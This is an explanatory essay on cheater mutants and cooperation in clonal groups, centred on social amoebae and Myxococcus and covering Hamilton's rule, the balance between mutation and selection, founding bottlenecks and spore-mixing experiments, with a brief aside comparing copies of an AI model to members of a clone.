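# Cheater mutants and conflict in clonal groups, and what they suggest about copies of an AI model

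## What cheating means in a group of clones

A clonal group consists of cells or animals that descend asexually from one ancestor and so carry the same genes, apart from new mutations. Examples include the cells of a human body, the bacteria that grow from a single cell on a dish, and the workers of some ant colonies. A cheater is an individual that takes the benefits of group cooperation while contributing less than its share. Cheaters keep appearing in clonal groups, even though the members should have nothing to fight over in evolutionary terms, because whichever of them reproduces passes on the same genes. Jahan, Larsen and colleagues, in *Group Maintenance in Aggregative Multicellularity*, review the two microbes in which biologists have studied the problem most closely, and report that cheater mutants are easy to find in both and readily increase in the laboratory.

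### Two microbes that build with their dead

Both microbes live in soil, and both build a common structure when food runs out. *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a social amoeba, spends most of its life as a single cell eating bacteria. Starving amoebae follow a chemical signal towards one another and gather into a slug of tens to hundreds of thousands of cells. The slug crawls to a suitable spot and turns into a fruiting body, a stalk with a ball of spores on top. The spores can lie dormant through cold, heat and drought, but the stalk cells die. The share of cells that die this way is about 20% according to *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023) and about 25% according to *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba* (Gilbert, Foster and colleagues, 2007). The stalk seems to be useful mainly because it helps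 spores travel. *Cooperation and conflict in the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum* (Medina, Shreenidhi and colleagues) describes experiments that used fruit flies in place of the small animals of the forest floor. The flies spread fewer spores after the experimenters had knocked the fruiting bodies over.

The bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* hunts other bacteria in swarms, whose members pool the compounds that kill and digest the prey. When the cells starve, they glide together into mounds, where a minority turn into round, hardy spores. Most of the others burst, and their contents feed the survivors.

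Estimates of the share of cells that die vary widely. Jahan and colleagues put it at more than 90%. *Transcriptome dynamics of the Myxococcus xanthus multicellular developmental program* reports that about 10% of cells become spores, about 60% die, and the rest survive as rod-shaped cells around the fruiting body. A 2025 review, *Cell differentiation, aging, and death in spatially organized yeast communities*, gives 20% spores, 30% rods and 50% dead. It adds that how many cells die depends on conditions, so the estimates may differ partly because the share that died differed.

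By any of these figures, a bacterium can gain far more by cheating than an amoeba can. An amoeba that never joined the stalk would raise its chance of becoming a spore from 75 or 80% to 100%, a gain of a third at most. A *Myxococcus* cell that always became a spore would raise its chance from about 10% to 100%.

### Kinds of cheater

Both species build fruiting bodies by gathering cells that are already there, so unrelated neighbours can end up in the same one. Biologists call a group or body made of cells from more than one genetic lineage a chimera. Medina and colleagues consider two strains, A and B, that enter a chimera in equal numbers. If neither cheats, half the spores come from each strain. If 60% come from A, A has cheated B.

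The count alone does not show how A did it. A may put fewer cells into stalk whether it is alone or in a mixture, which Medina and colleagues call fixed cheating. Or A may be a facultative cheater, one that exploits others in mixed groups but cooperates normally among its own kind. Suppose each strain, when alone, turns 80% of its cells into spores and 20% into stalk. In the mixture, A might raise its own spore percentage to 90% or push B's down to 70%, and both count as facultative cheating. A real example is an amoeba mutant without a working copy of the gene *chtC*. According to Walker and colleagues, it gains in mixed groups but builds normal fruiting bodies when alone, with no obvious disadvantage.

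An obligate cheater cannot perform the cooperative task even when alone with its own kind. The standard example is the amoeba mutant *fbxA*⁻, which lacks a working *fbxA* gene. Mixed with normal cells, it produces more than its share of the spores, but by itself it builds no proper fruiting body and makes few spores or none. Obligate cheaters endanger a population because, as they spread, they displace the cooperators they depend on. A facultative cheater can take over completely and every survivor will still be able to build a fruiting body.

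Reviewers disagree about facultative cheating in *Myxococcus*. Jahan and colleagues write that it appears to be common among wild strains. Schaal, Manhes and Velicer (2024), in *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, hold that nobody has demonstrated it there and that all known cheaters in the species are obligate. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as cheating. Some wild strains make plenty of spores alone and even more alongside certain other strains. Schaal and colleagues call this exploitation, and they reserve "cheating" for a strain that contributes less and gains an advantage.

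To test whether a strain comes out ahead, they divide the number of spores each strain in a mixture made by the number of cells it started with, take the base-10 logarithm, and subtract the cooperator's figure from the suspect's. If one in ten of the suspect's cells became a spore and only one in a hundred of the cooperator's did, the result is 1, a tenfold advantage. The test does not require that cells intend to cheat or that the trait evolved for cheating. But when Schaal and colleagues raised one or both strains on poor food before mixing them, the cheaters' advantage generally shrank or disappeared. Whether a mutant is a cheater therefore depends on its partner and on what both strains ate before mixing, as well as on its genes.

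### Hamilton's rule

Why natural selection should ever favour a cell that dies for its neighbours was a long-standing puzzle. The usual answer goes back to the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, introduced a quantity called inclusive fitness, which adds to an individual's own reproduction its effects on the reproduction of relatives. The result that biologists now call Hamilton's rule says that selection favours costly help when

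*rb* > *c*

where *c* is what the helper loses in offspring, *b* is what the recipients gain, and *r* is the relatedness between them.

Relatedness is easy to misread. Medina and colleagues warn that it does not mean the overall fraction of genes that two individuals share. It measures how much likelier than chance a group member is to carry a gene variant that the helper carries. It is 1 in a pure clone and 0 in a random mixture, even if everyone in the mixture is nearly identical in the rest of their DNA. Gilbert and colleagues write it as

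*r* = (*p*ᵧ − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the frequency of the variant in the whole population and *p*ᵧ its frequency in the groups where its carriers live. Take a variant that 10% of the population carries. If its carriers live in groups where 10% have it, as they would after thorough mixing, *r* is 0. If the figure in their groups is 55%, *r* is 0.45/0.90, or one half. If everyone around them has it, *r* is 1.

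If an amoeba that becomes stalk gives up one expected descendant (*c* = 1) and its death adds 1.5 expected descendants among the spores (*b* = 1.5), then in a pure clone *rb* is 1.5, which exceeds *c*, and selection favours the sacrifice. At a relatedness of one half, *rb* is only 0.75, so selection opposes it. The threshold in this example is *r* = 2/3.

At *r* = 1 the rule reduces to *b* > *c*, so selection favours any trait that raises the group's total reproduction, whichever members bear the cost. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, describe the members' interests in this case as perfectly coincident. A gene in a stalk cell does as well when a clone-mate becomes a spore as it would if its own cell became one. Unequal fates within a clone are therefore not a sign of conflict. Amoebae that have fed on glucose become spores more often than amoebae that have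 not, but in a pure clone this only decides which copies do which job. Howe and colleagues also note that complex bodies with several kinds of sterile cell have evolved only in groups that grow by cell division from a common ancestor, which fits this account.

Biologists disagree about how much the rule explains. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that the rule's most general form holds for every case of natural selection, including cases with no kinship, and some biologists doubt that anything so abstract can count as an explanation. This doubt hardly affects the arithmetic for clones. It does mean that the rule gives the condition under which help spreads but doesn't explain what makes a particular cell help.

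### Why a clone does not stay at *r* = 1

Cells make mistakes when they copy their DNA, so a growing clone collects de novo mutations, genetic changes that arise within the group instead of coming in from outside. A few of these mutations can matter, even though one mutant with one altered gene barely changes the average relatedness in a fruiting body of 100,000 amoebae.

Howe and colleagues explain that Hamilton's rule depends on relatedness at the place in the genome that controls the trait, not on the average across the genome. Suppose a mutation keeps its carrier out of the stalk. The carrier's relatedness to its neighbours at that gene is 0, since none of them has the new variant, although they match it everywhere else. The mutant gets all the benefit and the other cells bear all the harm, so selection within the group favours the mutant just as if it were unrelated to them. Such mutants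 arise in the bacterium *Pseudomonas* in patients with chronic lung infections. Its cells secrete molecules that scavenge iron for all the cells nearby, and mutants that have stopped secreting them spread quickly by using what the others release.

The founding of the next group usually stops such a mutant. Most animals and plants pass through a single-cell bottleneck, in which one cell founds each new group. If that cell is a mutant, all its descendants are mutants too. They have no cooperating cells to exploit, and the group suffers the full harm of its own cheating. Jahan and colleagues describe the mutation as benefiting for a single generation.

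Many animals have a further safeguard. Early in development, they separate the germ line, whose cells found the next generation, from the soma, whose cells make up the rest of the body and leave no descendants in the next generation. A selfish mutation in the soma dies with the body, which is why Howe and colleagues hesitate to class cancer cells with other cheaters. A tumour can spread within its host but not to other hosts, apart from a few transmissible cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams.

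*Dictyostelium* and *Myxococcus* do not have to pass through a bottleneck, so a cheater that arises in one fruiting body can enter the next along with its victims. How common it then becomes depends on the mutation rate and how much cheating reduces fitness, and estimating this requires models.

A bottleneck wider than one cell can also help. Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, took *Myxococcus* through ten rounds of growth, starvation and hunting, and carried either 1% or 15% of the cells over to each new round. The representative clones they tested from the 1% lines still made as many spores as their ancestors, while those from the 15% lines made roughly a thousand times fewer. But the tighter bottleneck did not protect every cooperative trait. The 1% clones had become worse at hunting and their spores were slow to germinate,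 and this species does both cooperatively.

The lack of a bottleneck also does not always lead to visible problems. Howe and colleagues mention flatworms that have reproduced in laboratories for decades only by splitting in two and seem to function as well as their relatives that reproduce sexually.

### Trouble without a cheater

A cheater is a mutant that contributes less to the group than its parent strain does but leaves more descendants when the two are mixed. This gain distinguishes cheating from other ways a clonal group can break down, which may look much the same from the outside.

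Descendants of one clone can also diverge. Jahan and colleagues describe an experiment in which separate lines of *Myxococcus* soon became incompatible with one another or with their common ancestor. No foreign strain was present, so the lines can hardly have evolved the incompatibility as a defence against outsiders. More likely, each line changed in its own way, perhaps in the signals its cells use to move together, and the changed parts no longer worked together. A mixed group may then do badly even though none of its members has profited. Incompatibility and cheating can overlap, since a change that began as simple divergence may happen to make its carriers more likely to end up as spores. Judged by outcomes, those carriers are then cheaters, whatever the history of the change.

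Coordination can also fail among true clones, without any genetic difference. Colonies of the clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*, have no queen and consist of genetically identical workers. According to *Clonal raider ant brain transcriptomics identifies candidate molecular mechanisms*, the workers all lay eggs together for about 18 days and then all tend the brood for about 16. The larvae keep the workers synchronized. *Offspring chemical control of adult reproductive transitions in a social insect* identifies a scent from the larvae that stops the adults from laying, and describes earlier experiments that raised the level of an insulin-like hormone in adult ants. The larvae could no longer control the treated ants, and the colony's cycle broke down even though no genes had changed. Some clonal colonies police this kind of ill-timed laying, so enforcement can be useful even among genetically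 identical individuals.

Horned aphids duel with members of their own clone over feeding sites. *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids* found that relatedness affected neither whom they attacked nor how the contests went, and suggests that the duels may be cooperative, although they look like conflict.

Instances of an AI model are running copies that each have their own context and sometimes their own memory. They share their weights, the learned numbers that define the model, much as the cells of a young clone share their genes. This similarity may not settle whether instances will conflict. Shared genes remove the reason for conflict between cells because natural selection favors cells that leave behind more copies of those genes, and it is not obvious that anything selects among instances in a comparable way.

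## What models predict when cheaters arise by mutation

Van Dyken, Linksvayer and Wade (2011), in *Kin Selection–Mutation Balance*, analysed clonal groups in which the effects of helping simply add up and Hamilton's rule holds, so that *rb* exceeds *c*. Under these conditions, selection eventually eliminates every cheater lineage, but mutation keeps producing new ones. Cheaters therefore never disappear for good, and their share of the population settles at a steady level.

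### The balance between kin selection and mutation

The steady level follows from a standard result about harmful mutations, which Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, derives for organisms with a single copy of each gene. Suppose that normal individuals turn into mutants at a rate *u* per generation, and that mutants leave fewer descendants by a fraction *s*. If *q* is the frequency of mutants, it changes in each generation by about

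*u*(1 − *q*) − *sq*(1 − *q*)

The first term is the supply of new mutants, which can come only from individuals that are still normal. The second is the loss through selection, which is tiny while mutants are rare because there are few to remove. The two terms cancel when

*q* = *u* / *s*

For a cheater, Hamilton's rule supplies *s*. The cheater saves the cost *c*. But its neighbours are likelier than chance to be cheaters as well, to a degree that *r* measures, so on average it misses out on help worth *rb*. Its net loss is *rb* − *c*, and the frequency of cheaters settles near

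*q* = *u* / (*rb* − *c*)

This approximation is good when selection is weak and mutation is rare. As Van Dyken and colleagues describe, *q* never falls to zero while mutation continues, and *q* stays low as long as *u* is far below *rb* − *c*.

Suppose that one offspring in 100,000 is a new cheater (*u* = 0.00001), that receiving help adds half of an individual's normal reproduction (*b* = 0.5), and that giving it subtracts a tenth (*c* = 0.1). These round numbers are only illustrative, and measuring actual rates of mutation to cheating requires evolution experiments.

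| Relatedness *r* | *rb* − *c* | Frequency of cheaters | Cheaters per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.000025 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.000067 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.0004 | 400 |
| 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 2,000 |
| 0.2 | 0 | no balance | – |

Lowering relatedness adds few cheaters at first and many more as it nears 0.2. Halving relatedness from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the number of cheaters by less than three, while halving it again to 0.25 multiplies the number by six. At 0.2, selection stops removing cheaters, and mutation alone will slowly replace every cooperator. Below 0.2, selection favors cheaters and speeds up the replacement.

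The fraction 1/(*rb* − *c*) is also the average number of cheaters that one new mutation produces before its lineage dies out, counting the first mutant and all its descendants. That number is 2.5 in a pure clone and 40 at *r* = 0.25.

In the formula, *r* reduces *b* but not *c*, and it weakens selection in the same way on any gene whose effects fall on relatives. *Theoretical Predictions for Sociogenomic Data* (2016) works through a gene that acts in mothers and affects whether their young survive. Some of the young that die because of the mother's gene variant did not inherit it, so the deaths change its frequency only half as fast as they would if the gene acted in the young themselves. Selection therefore removes broken versions of a helping gene more slowly than broken versions of an equally important gene that individuals need for themselves.

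### The cheater load

Even rare cheaters slightly lower a population's average reproduction, an effect Van Dyken and colleagues call the cheater load. They find that this load favours ways of controlling cheaters, such as policing, but that raising relatedness reduces it more efficiently than policing what individuals lose and gain by cooperating.

The simple formula gives the same ranking. If every cheater deprives the population of *b* − *c*, the load is *q*(*b* − *c*), which is 0.00016 of normal reproduction at *r* = 0.25. Doubling *b* or halving *c* would reduce the load to 0.00006, and doubling *r* would reduce it to about 0.00003. In a pure clone, the load equals *u* whatever the values of *b* and *c*.

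Another way to lower the load is to make cheating mutations harmful to the mutant. *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture* describes simulated patches founded by ten cooperators. The patches grew as fast as the model allowed unless mutation produced cheaters, which slowed them. In some of the cooperators, the gene for cooperation also controlled a trait that the cell needed to grow, so a mutant that stopped cooperating also lost that trait and could not multiply. Patches with more of these cooperators sent out more migrants. In the long run, though, linking the two traits did not affect whether cheaters could invade.

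### A large clone is never pure

The balance describes a whole population over many generations, but mutants also build up within a single body as it grows. Suppose a body grows from one cell to about 1.1 trillion by doubling 40 times, and each daughter cell has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying a new cheater mutation. Existing mutants multiply as fast as normal cells, so each doubling adds about one mutant per million cells. After 40 doublings there are about 40 mutants per million cells, or about 40 million in all.

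That figure is an average over many bodies, and most bodies would have fewer cheaters. Rare cases in which the mutation happens early pull the average up. A mutation in the first division, for example, would turn half the body into cheaters, but this would happen in only about two bodies in a million. The calculation also assumes that mutants divide no faster than other cells. If mutants divide faster, there will be more of them.

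Kraemer and Velicer (2011) do not expect *Myxococcus* fruiting bodies to be entirely clonal, because mutations arise in the bacterium's genome of more than nine million DNA letters (*Endemic Social Diversity Within Natural Kin Groups of a Cooperative Bacterium*).

### Why founding from one cell works

If a million new bodies each start from a single cell, picked at random from the body with 40 mutants per million, about 40 will consist entirely of cheaters and the rest will start with none. If each new body instead started from 1,000 cells, about 4% would have at least one mutant founder. With 100,000 founders, a plausible number for an amoeba fruiting body, about 98% would.

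Forty in every million founding cells are mutants in all three cases, so the bottleneck does not reduce the proportion of mutants that get through. After a wide bottleneck, nearly every mutant still has cooperators to exploit, so cheaters start each round of growth at the frequency they reached in the last one and then increase further. After a single-cell bottleneck, mutants have no cooperators to exploit, and selection between bodies removes them. New mutants will arise in the bodies that remain, but they too have to pass through the next bottleneck.

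By the same reasoning, if *k* founders come at random from a large population and multiply equally, two cells in the grown group descend from the same founder with probability 1/*k*, so the relatedness *r* is 1/*k*. In the earlier example, four founders give a relatedness of 0.25 and 400 cheaters per million. A fifth founder lowers relatedness to 0.2, and mutation and selection no longer balance.

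In *The Concurrent Evolution of Cooperation and the Population Structures that Support it*, Powers, Penn and Watson (2011) argue that cooperation can cause small founding groups to evolve. In their model, individuals inherit a social behaviour and a preference for the number of founders in a group. Cooperators do better in groups with few founders, so genes for small groups and genes for cooperation increasingly occur in the same individuals. Genes for small groups then spread because their carriers tend to have cooperative neighbours.

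### How group size and mutation rate trade off

Some groups reproduce by splitting, with no single founding cell. Takeuchi, Mitarai and Kaneko (2020), in *A scaling law of multilevel evolution*, examined how large such groups can be before cheating wins. They simulated 500,000 members divided into groups. The members could represent cells in a body or molecules in a protocell, a simple membrane-bound bag of genes like those that probably preceded modern cells.

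Each member inherits a degree of altruism. More altruistic members leave fewer descendants than their group-mates, but groups with higher average altruism leave more descendants overall. In each generation, the program draws 500,000 new members from the old ones, with probability proportional to fitness. With probability *m*, a mutation randomly raises or lowers a new member's altruism. A group that exceeds *N* members splits randomly in two, an empty group disappears, and members never move between groups. Takeuchi and colleagues then recorded whether average altruism rose or fell.

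Larger groups and higher mutation rates both helped cheating. Along the line where selection within groups exactly offset selection between them, the two obeyed

*N* × *m*<sup>*α*</sup> = constant

The exponent *α* determines how much the mutation rate must fall to offset an increase in group size. In earlier protocell simulations by the same researchers, it was about one half, so a population whose groups doubled in size had to cut its mutation rate to a quarter to stay on the line. With an exponent of 1, halving the mutation rate would be enough. With an exponent of 0, only group size would matter.

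How mutation affects variation determines the exponent. Selection can act between groups only if the groups differ, and within them only if their members differ. At the balance point, the variance between groups times the strength of selection between them equals the same product within groups.

When altruism varied by degrees and selection was weak, the exponent fell towards 0. Mutation made members of a group differ, but some new variants then became predominant in their groups by chance, so the groups differed too. Variance within groups and variance between groups rose in proportion, and the mutation rate cancelled out.

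When members were either altruists or cheaters and could mutate both ways, the exponent rose towards 1 as selection weakened. Here mutation pushed every group towards an even mixture of the two types, which made members of a group differ as much as possible and made the groups alike. An earlier formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, in which the critical group size is proportional to 1/*m*, has the same exponent. The two-type case is probably the closer match for a cheater that results from a single broken gene, such as *fbxA*⁻, although a broken gene seldom mutates back.

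With strong selection, the simulated groups went through cycles. They grew and divided while cheating slowly increased inside them, and then they began to shrink. In a few groups that had shrunk almost to nothing, altruists became predominant again by chance, and the group recovered. These severe accidental bottlenecks had the same effect as regular ones. Such recoveries were extremely rare, but Takeuchi and colleagues found them every time they traced the ancestors of the surviving groups.

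The model assumes that the strength of selection stays constant as altruism changes, so it describes only short-term evolution. Takeuchi and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test whether living groups follow the law.

### When mutation itself lowers relatedness

In the formula *u*/(*rb* − *c*), relatedness is a fixed number that depends on how groups form. Frank treats it as something that mutation can change. In his model each member of a group puts a share *z* of its effort into competing with its neighbours. If the group's average is *z*ᵧ, the member's fitness is

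(*z* / *z*ᵧ) × (1 − *z*ᵧ)

The first factor is the member's slice of what the group produces, which grows as it competes harder than the others. The second is the size of the whole, which shrinks as they all compete harder. The two pressures balance at

*z* = 1 − *r*

In a pure clone, members don't compete, and each has a fitness of 1. At a relatedness of 0.75, members spend a quarter of their effort on competition. Their competitive efforts cancel out, so each member has a fitness of only 0.75.

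Here *r* is the fraction of the total variation in competitiveness that lies between groups. Frank applied the model to protocells that each hold *k* chromosomes and do not exchange them with other cells. Each mutation is equally likely to make a chromosome slightly more or slightly less competitive. In his simulations, raising the mutation rate or the size of each mutation's effect lowered *r* and increased competition, although the family tree of the chromosomes followed the same rules as before. When a cell divided, each daughter received a random sample of chromosomes, which made the chromosomes within a cell more alike again, but less so when *k* was large. Frank concludes that selection for cooperation depends on the pattern of variation, not on genealogy as such.

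Mutant cheaters can spread even in colonies that start from identical cells. Frank describes microbes that live in temporary patches and divide their energy between grabbing food quickly and turning it efficiently into offspring. Cells that grab food faster outcompete their neighbours but waste more of it. Without mutation, cells evolve the division that serves their colony best, and longer-lived colonies evolve to use food more efficiently. With mutation, this trend reverses in long-lived colonies. The longer a colony lasts, the more rounds of competition take place between mutants and their neighbours, and the more energy its cells devote to grabbing food. In very long-lived colonies, cells devote almost all their energy to grabbing food, and the yield is very low. A tenfold higher mutation rate increases the waste. A clonal start therefore protects cooperation only for a time, and how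 long depends on the mutation rate.

### Critical mutation rates

If mutation lowers relatedness, it raises the frequency of cheaters in two ways, by producing more of them and by weakening the selection that removes them. Cooperation may then collapse above some mutation rate. The simple balance has such a threshold even when relatedness is fixed, because the frequency of cheaters, *q*, reaches 1 when *u* equals *rb* − *c*. At *r* = 0.25 in the earlier example, the threshold would be a mutation rate of 2.5% per generation.

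Gerrish and Ferreira (2018), in *A thermodynamic limit constrains complexity and primitive social function*, modelled populations in which cooperators form clusters. At low mutation rates, the clusters outcompete the cheaters that appear among them. Above a threshold, cheaters appear in so many places that their descendants break up the clusters. Cooperators then meet fewer other cooperators, selection starts to favour cheaters, and cooperation disappears. When they let the mutation rate evolve, it crossed the threshold on its own after thousands of generations, and cheaters rapidly took over. They suggest that a similar interplay between rising mutation rates and the loss of cooperation leads to cancer.

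A much more forgiving threshold appears in Kaveh, Veller and Nowak (2016), in *Games of multicellularity*, where every group grows from one cell. Daughter cells stay with their parent until the group has *n* cells, and after that each new cell leaves to start a group of its own. Within a group a cooperator pays a cost *C* to give each partner a benefit *B*, and higher payoffs make cells divide faster. Each new cell differs in type from its parent with probability *u*. For groups of two, cooperators are the commoner type as long as

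*u* < ½ (1 − *C*/*B*)

With *B* = 5 and *C* = 1 the critical rate is 0.4, so cooperators stay in the majority even if almost four in ten offspring switch type. The critical rate falls to 0.281 for groups of ten and 0.231 for groups of twenty, the largest size that Kaveh and colleagues calculated.

No ordinary mutation is nearly that frequent. Kaveh and colleagues are considering faster kinds of change, such as genetic switches and chemical marks on DNA. Their threshold is also only the point at which cooperators cease to be the majority, which is milder than collapse. Cheaters in the model turn back into cooperators as often as cooperators turn into cheaters, so mutation alone can never eliminate cooperation. Real mutations break genes far more easily than they repair them, so the figure of 0.4 is better as evidence that a single-cell bottleneck is powerful than as an estimate of how much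 mutation living groups could withstand.

Some mutation may even help cooperation where members punish cheaters. In *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (2010), players on a grid choose whether to contribute to a common good and whether to punish those who don't. Without cheaters, cooperators who punish do no better or worse than those who don't, so nothing maintains punishment. A tiny mutation rate keeps supplying a few cheaters, which gives the punishers a large advantage. At a high enough mutation rate, cheaters spread anyway, because mutation scatters them so widely that clustering no longer helps cooperators much. With heavier fines, it takes a higher mutation rate for cheaters to spread.

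### If the assumptions fail

The formula *u*/(*rb* − *c*) assumes that each additional cooperator is worth as much as the last. Some tasks instead need a minimum number of cooperators and gain nothing from more. In a group well above the minimum, a lone cheater keeps the resources that cooperating would use and harms nobody, so selection does not remove it until cheaters have accumulated and the group is close to failing. Whether cheaters or cooperators do better then depends on how many groups are near the minimum as well as on *r*.

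In other tasks the first few cooperators provide most of the benefit. Game theorists call this a snowdrift game, after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift, each of whom would rather let the other shovel but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck. Powers and colleagues give yeast cells that secrete a digestive enzyme as an example. Each type does better when it is rare, so cheaters and cooperators both persist without any new mutations. Liu et al. (2022) expect the two to coexist only when something gives cheaters higher fitness while they are less common.

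A mixture of cheaters and cooperators in nature is therefore weak evidence for a balance between mutation and selection, although Van Dyken and colleagues offer that balance as an explanation for the many known cases. The age and number of the cheaters are more informative, because cheaters maintained by mutation should be rare and their lineages young, whereas a snowdrift game can keep a cheater lineage common for a very long time. Biologists can look for this difference in DNA. *Genetic signatures of microbial altruism and cheating* reports signs of rapid adaptive evolution in social amoebae, which suggest continuing conflict.

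All of these models also require offspring to inherit cheating. An amoeba that becomes a spore because it happened to eat well does not pass that advantage on to its descendants. If lapses in cooperation occur at a rate *u* and are not inherited, a fraction *u* of the population lapses in each generation, whatever the relatedness. Selection can neither reduce that fraction nor make the lapses spread. A faulty developmental process could still make lapses very common, which would harm the group without any cheater lineage evolving.

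Finally, cooperative groups must be able to leave more descendants than uncooperative ones. Frank considers what happens when a shortage of space or food holds all groups to roughly the same output. Cooperative groups then gain little from cooperating, so selection between groups weakens and competition within them increases. If every group sent out the same number of migrants, a single-cell bottleneck would still sort the mutants into groups of their own, but those groups would do as well as any other, so selection would no longer remove the mutants and they would accumulate.

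## Known cheater mutants mixed with their parent strain

The models assume values for how much a cheater gains within a group and how much it harms the group. Biologists can measure both by mixing a mutant with its parent strain. The two strains often differ in a single gene, so the mixture resembles a clone in which a mutation has arisen, except that the experimenter chooses the mutation and its starting frequency.

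### The mixing assay

The experimenter grows the mutant and parent separately, counts the cells and mixes them at a known ratio. One strain carries a marker, such as a fluorescent protein or antibiotic resistance, to distinguish it from the other. The experimenter puts the mixture on a surface without food, where the cells starve and build fruiting bodies. The experimenter then kills every cell that has not become a spore, using detergent for amoebae and heat for *Myxococcus*, and compares the mutant's share of the spores with its share of the starting cells.

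Santorelli, Kuspa and colleagues (2013), in *A new social gene in Dictyostelium discoideum, chtB*, mixed an amoeba mutant, *chtB*, in equal numbers with its parent strain, which carried a fluorescent label. The mutant produced 59.9% of the spores. As a control, they mixed the labelled parent with unlabelled parent cells. The unlabelled cells produced 50.1% of the spores, so the label made no difference.

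A strain's share of the spores can also change for reasons that have little to do with competition. Strassmann and Queller (2011), in *Evolution of Cooperation and Control of Cheating in a Social Microbe*, mention that some strains build longer stalks even when alone, and that some lose more cells from the slug as it crawls. Experimenters therefore also test each strain by itself. Alone, *chtB* turned 83.1% of its cells into spores and its parent 71.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference was real and each strain behaved in the mixture as it did alone, the mutant's share would have been 83.1/(83.1 + 71.5), or about 54%. Its actual share was significantly higher, so Santorelli and colleagues classify *chtB* as a facultative cheater.

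They also found that when parent cells developed alongside the mutant, fewer of them switched on a gene typical of future spores. The number that switched on a gene typical of future stalk cells did not rise, so it is unclear what became of the missing spores. The *chtC* mutant cheats differently. In *Cheating by Exploitation of Developmental Prestalk Patterning in Dictyostelium discoideum*, Khare and Shaulsky (2010) found that some of the mutant's future stalk cells become future spores instead. In a mixture, parent cells then tend to take their places in the stalk.

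### A search through the whole genome

*Cheating is easy -- for the social amoeba* (2008), an announcement from Baylor College of Medicine, describes how researchers there and at Rice University searched the roughly 10,000 genes of *Dictyostelium* to find out how many can produce a cheater when disabled. The team made a pool of 10,000 mutants by inserting DNA at random places in the genome, which usually disables whatever gene it lands in. They put the pool through 20 rounds of growth, starvation and germination, and any mutant that became spores more readily than its neighbours grew more common with each round. Finally, they picked mutants from the pool and tested each one in an equal mixture with the parent strain.

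The *chtB* mutant came from this search. Santorelli and colleagues later found from the stored DNA that it had become 7.4 times as common by the tenth round and 26.4 times as common by the twentieth. That is a gain of about 25% per round at first and about 14% per round later. The slowdown would make sense if other cheaters were also becoming more common, leaving fewer cooperators to exploit.

The search found cheating mutations in well over 100 genes. Washington University in St. Louis' *Cheating — and getting away with it* gives a count of roughly 180, while *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe* (2019) keeps 99 after discarding insertions that fell between genes. The genes have little in common, with roles that include signalling between cells, making chemicals and breaking down proteins.

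The number of genes that can produce cheaters affects the balance between mutation and selection, because the rate *u* at which cheaters arise is the sum of the rates for all those genes. With a hundred such genes, *u* is on the order of a hundred times the rate at which any one of them breaks, so a clone can't avoid cheaters by protecting only a few.

Most of the mutants the team tested seemed to develop normally when alone, but the researchers had kept only strains that could build fruiting bodies by themselves. The result therefore doesn't show that most cheating mutations are harmless to the group. Because the researchers had excluded obligate cheaters, the full number of genes that can produce a cheater of either kind is probably larger. According to Walker and colleagues, only the *chtB* and *chtC* mutants had been characterized by 2023.

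### How far an obligate cheater can spread

The obligate cheater *fbxA*⁻ makes few or no spores alone, so it would be disastrous if it took over. Gilbert and colleagues measured how it fares at different frequencies. They put 12.5 million cells on each filter, with the mutant making up 5, 25, 50 or 75% of them, and ran each strain alone for comparison. To tell which strain the spores came from, they grew colonies from single spores and checked which survived an antibiotic that only the mutant could resist.

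*fbxA*⁻ formed more than its share of the spores in every mixture. The two strains had grown equally fast on their own before starvation, so the mutant must have gained its advantage during development. But the more mutants a mixture contained, the fewer spores it produced in total.

Whether the mutant spreads depends on both of these effects. In a thoroughly mixed population, every fruiting body contains the same proportion of mutants and loses the same fraction of its output. The loss falls equally on mutants and cooperators, so only the mutant's advantage within the group determines whether it spreads. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that *fbxA*⁻ would spread until it made up at least 75% of such a population, the highest frequency they tested in a mixture, severely reducing spore production as it did so.

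When relatedness is higher, mutants are concentrated in certain fruiting bodies and suffer most of the loss themselves. Gilbert and colleagues wanted to find the point at which the mutant stops gaining. They multiplied its advantage within each mixture by the mixture's total spore output relative to that of the parent alone. A product above 1 means a mutant cell leaves more spores than a normal cell in a normal fruiting body.

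The mixtures show the critical relatedness directly. When a mutant is still very rare in the population, *p* in the formula for relatedness is almost 0, so *r* is simply the mutant's frequency in its own groups. A mixture with 25% mutants therefore shows how a rare mutant would do at a relatedness of 0.25. The product fell to 1 at about that point, so *fbxA*⁻ could not invade at any higher relatedness. For example, using invented numbers, a mutant that took 1.25 times its share of the spores would just break even in a fruiting body that produced 80% of the normal number (1.25 × 0.8 = 1).

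An earlier experiment by other researchers had found a larger advantage for the same mutant. Gilbert and colleagues repeated the calculation with that figure and found that the mutant still could not invade at the relatedness they had measured in the wild.

### Relatedness on deer dung

The wild samples came mostly from the dung of white-tailed deer at a biological station in Virginia. Gilbert and colleagues brought dung pellets indoors, waited for fruiting bodies to appear, and compared DNA at three highly variable places in the genome. Two unrelated clones would match at all three only about once in 200 comparisons.

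The researchers first ground up 88 fruiting bodies whole and found DNA from a single clone in 68 of them, or 77%. This method could not show how many cells each clone had contributed to the mixed fruiting bodies, so they assumed equal shares, which gave a minimum relatedness of 0.86. They then examined 1,039 individual spores from another 75 fruiting bodies. Of these fruiting bodies, 69, or 92%, contained a single clone, and the other six contained two or three. Average relatedness was 0.684 within the six chimeras and 0.975 overall, far above the 0.25 that *fbxA*⁻ can tolerate. The reason for this high relatedness is uncertain. Relatedness among amoebae in soil samples of a fifth of a gram is only about 0.52, so the cells may sort themselves by kinship before they form fruiting bodies, or clones may grow in separate patches on dung.

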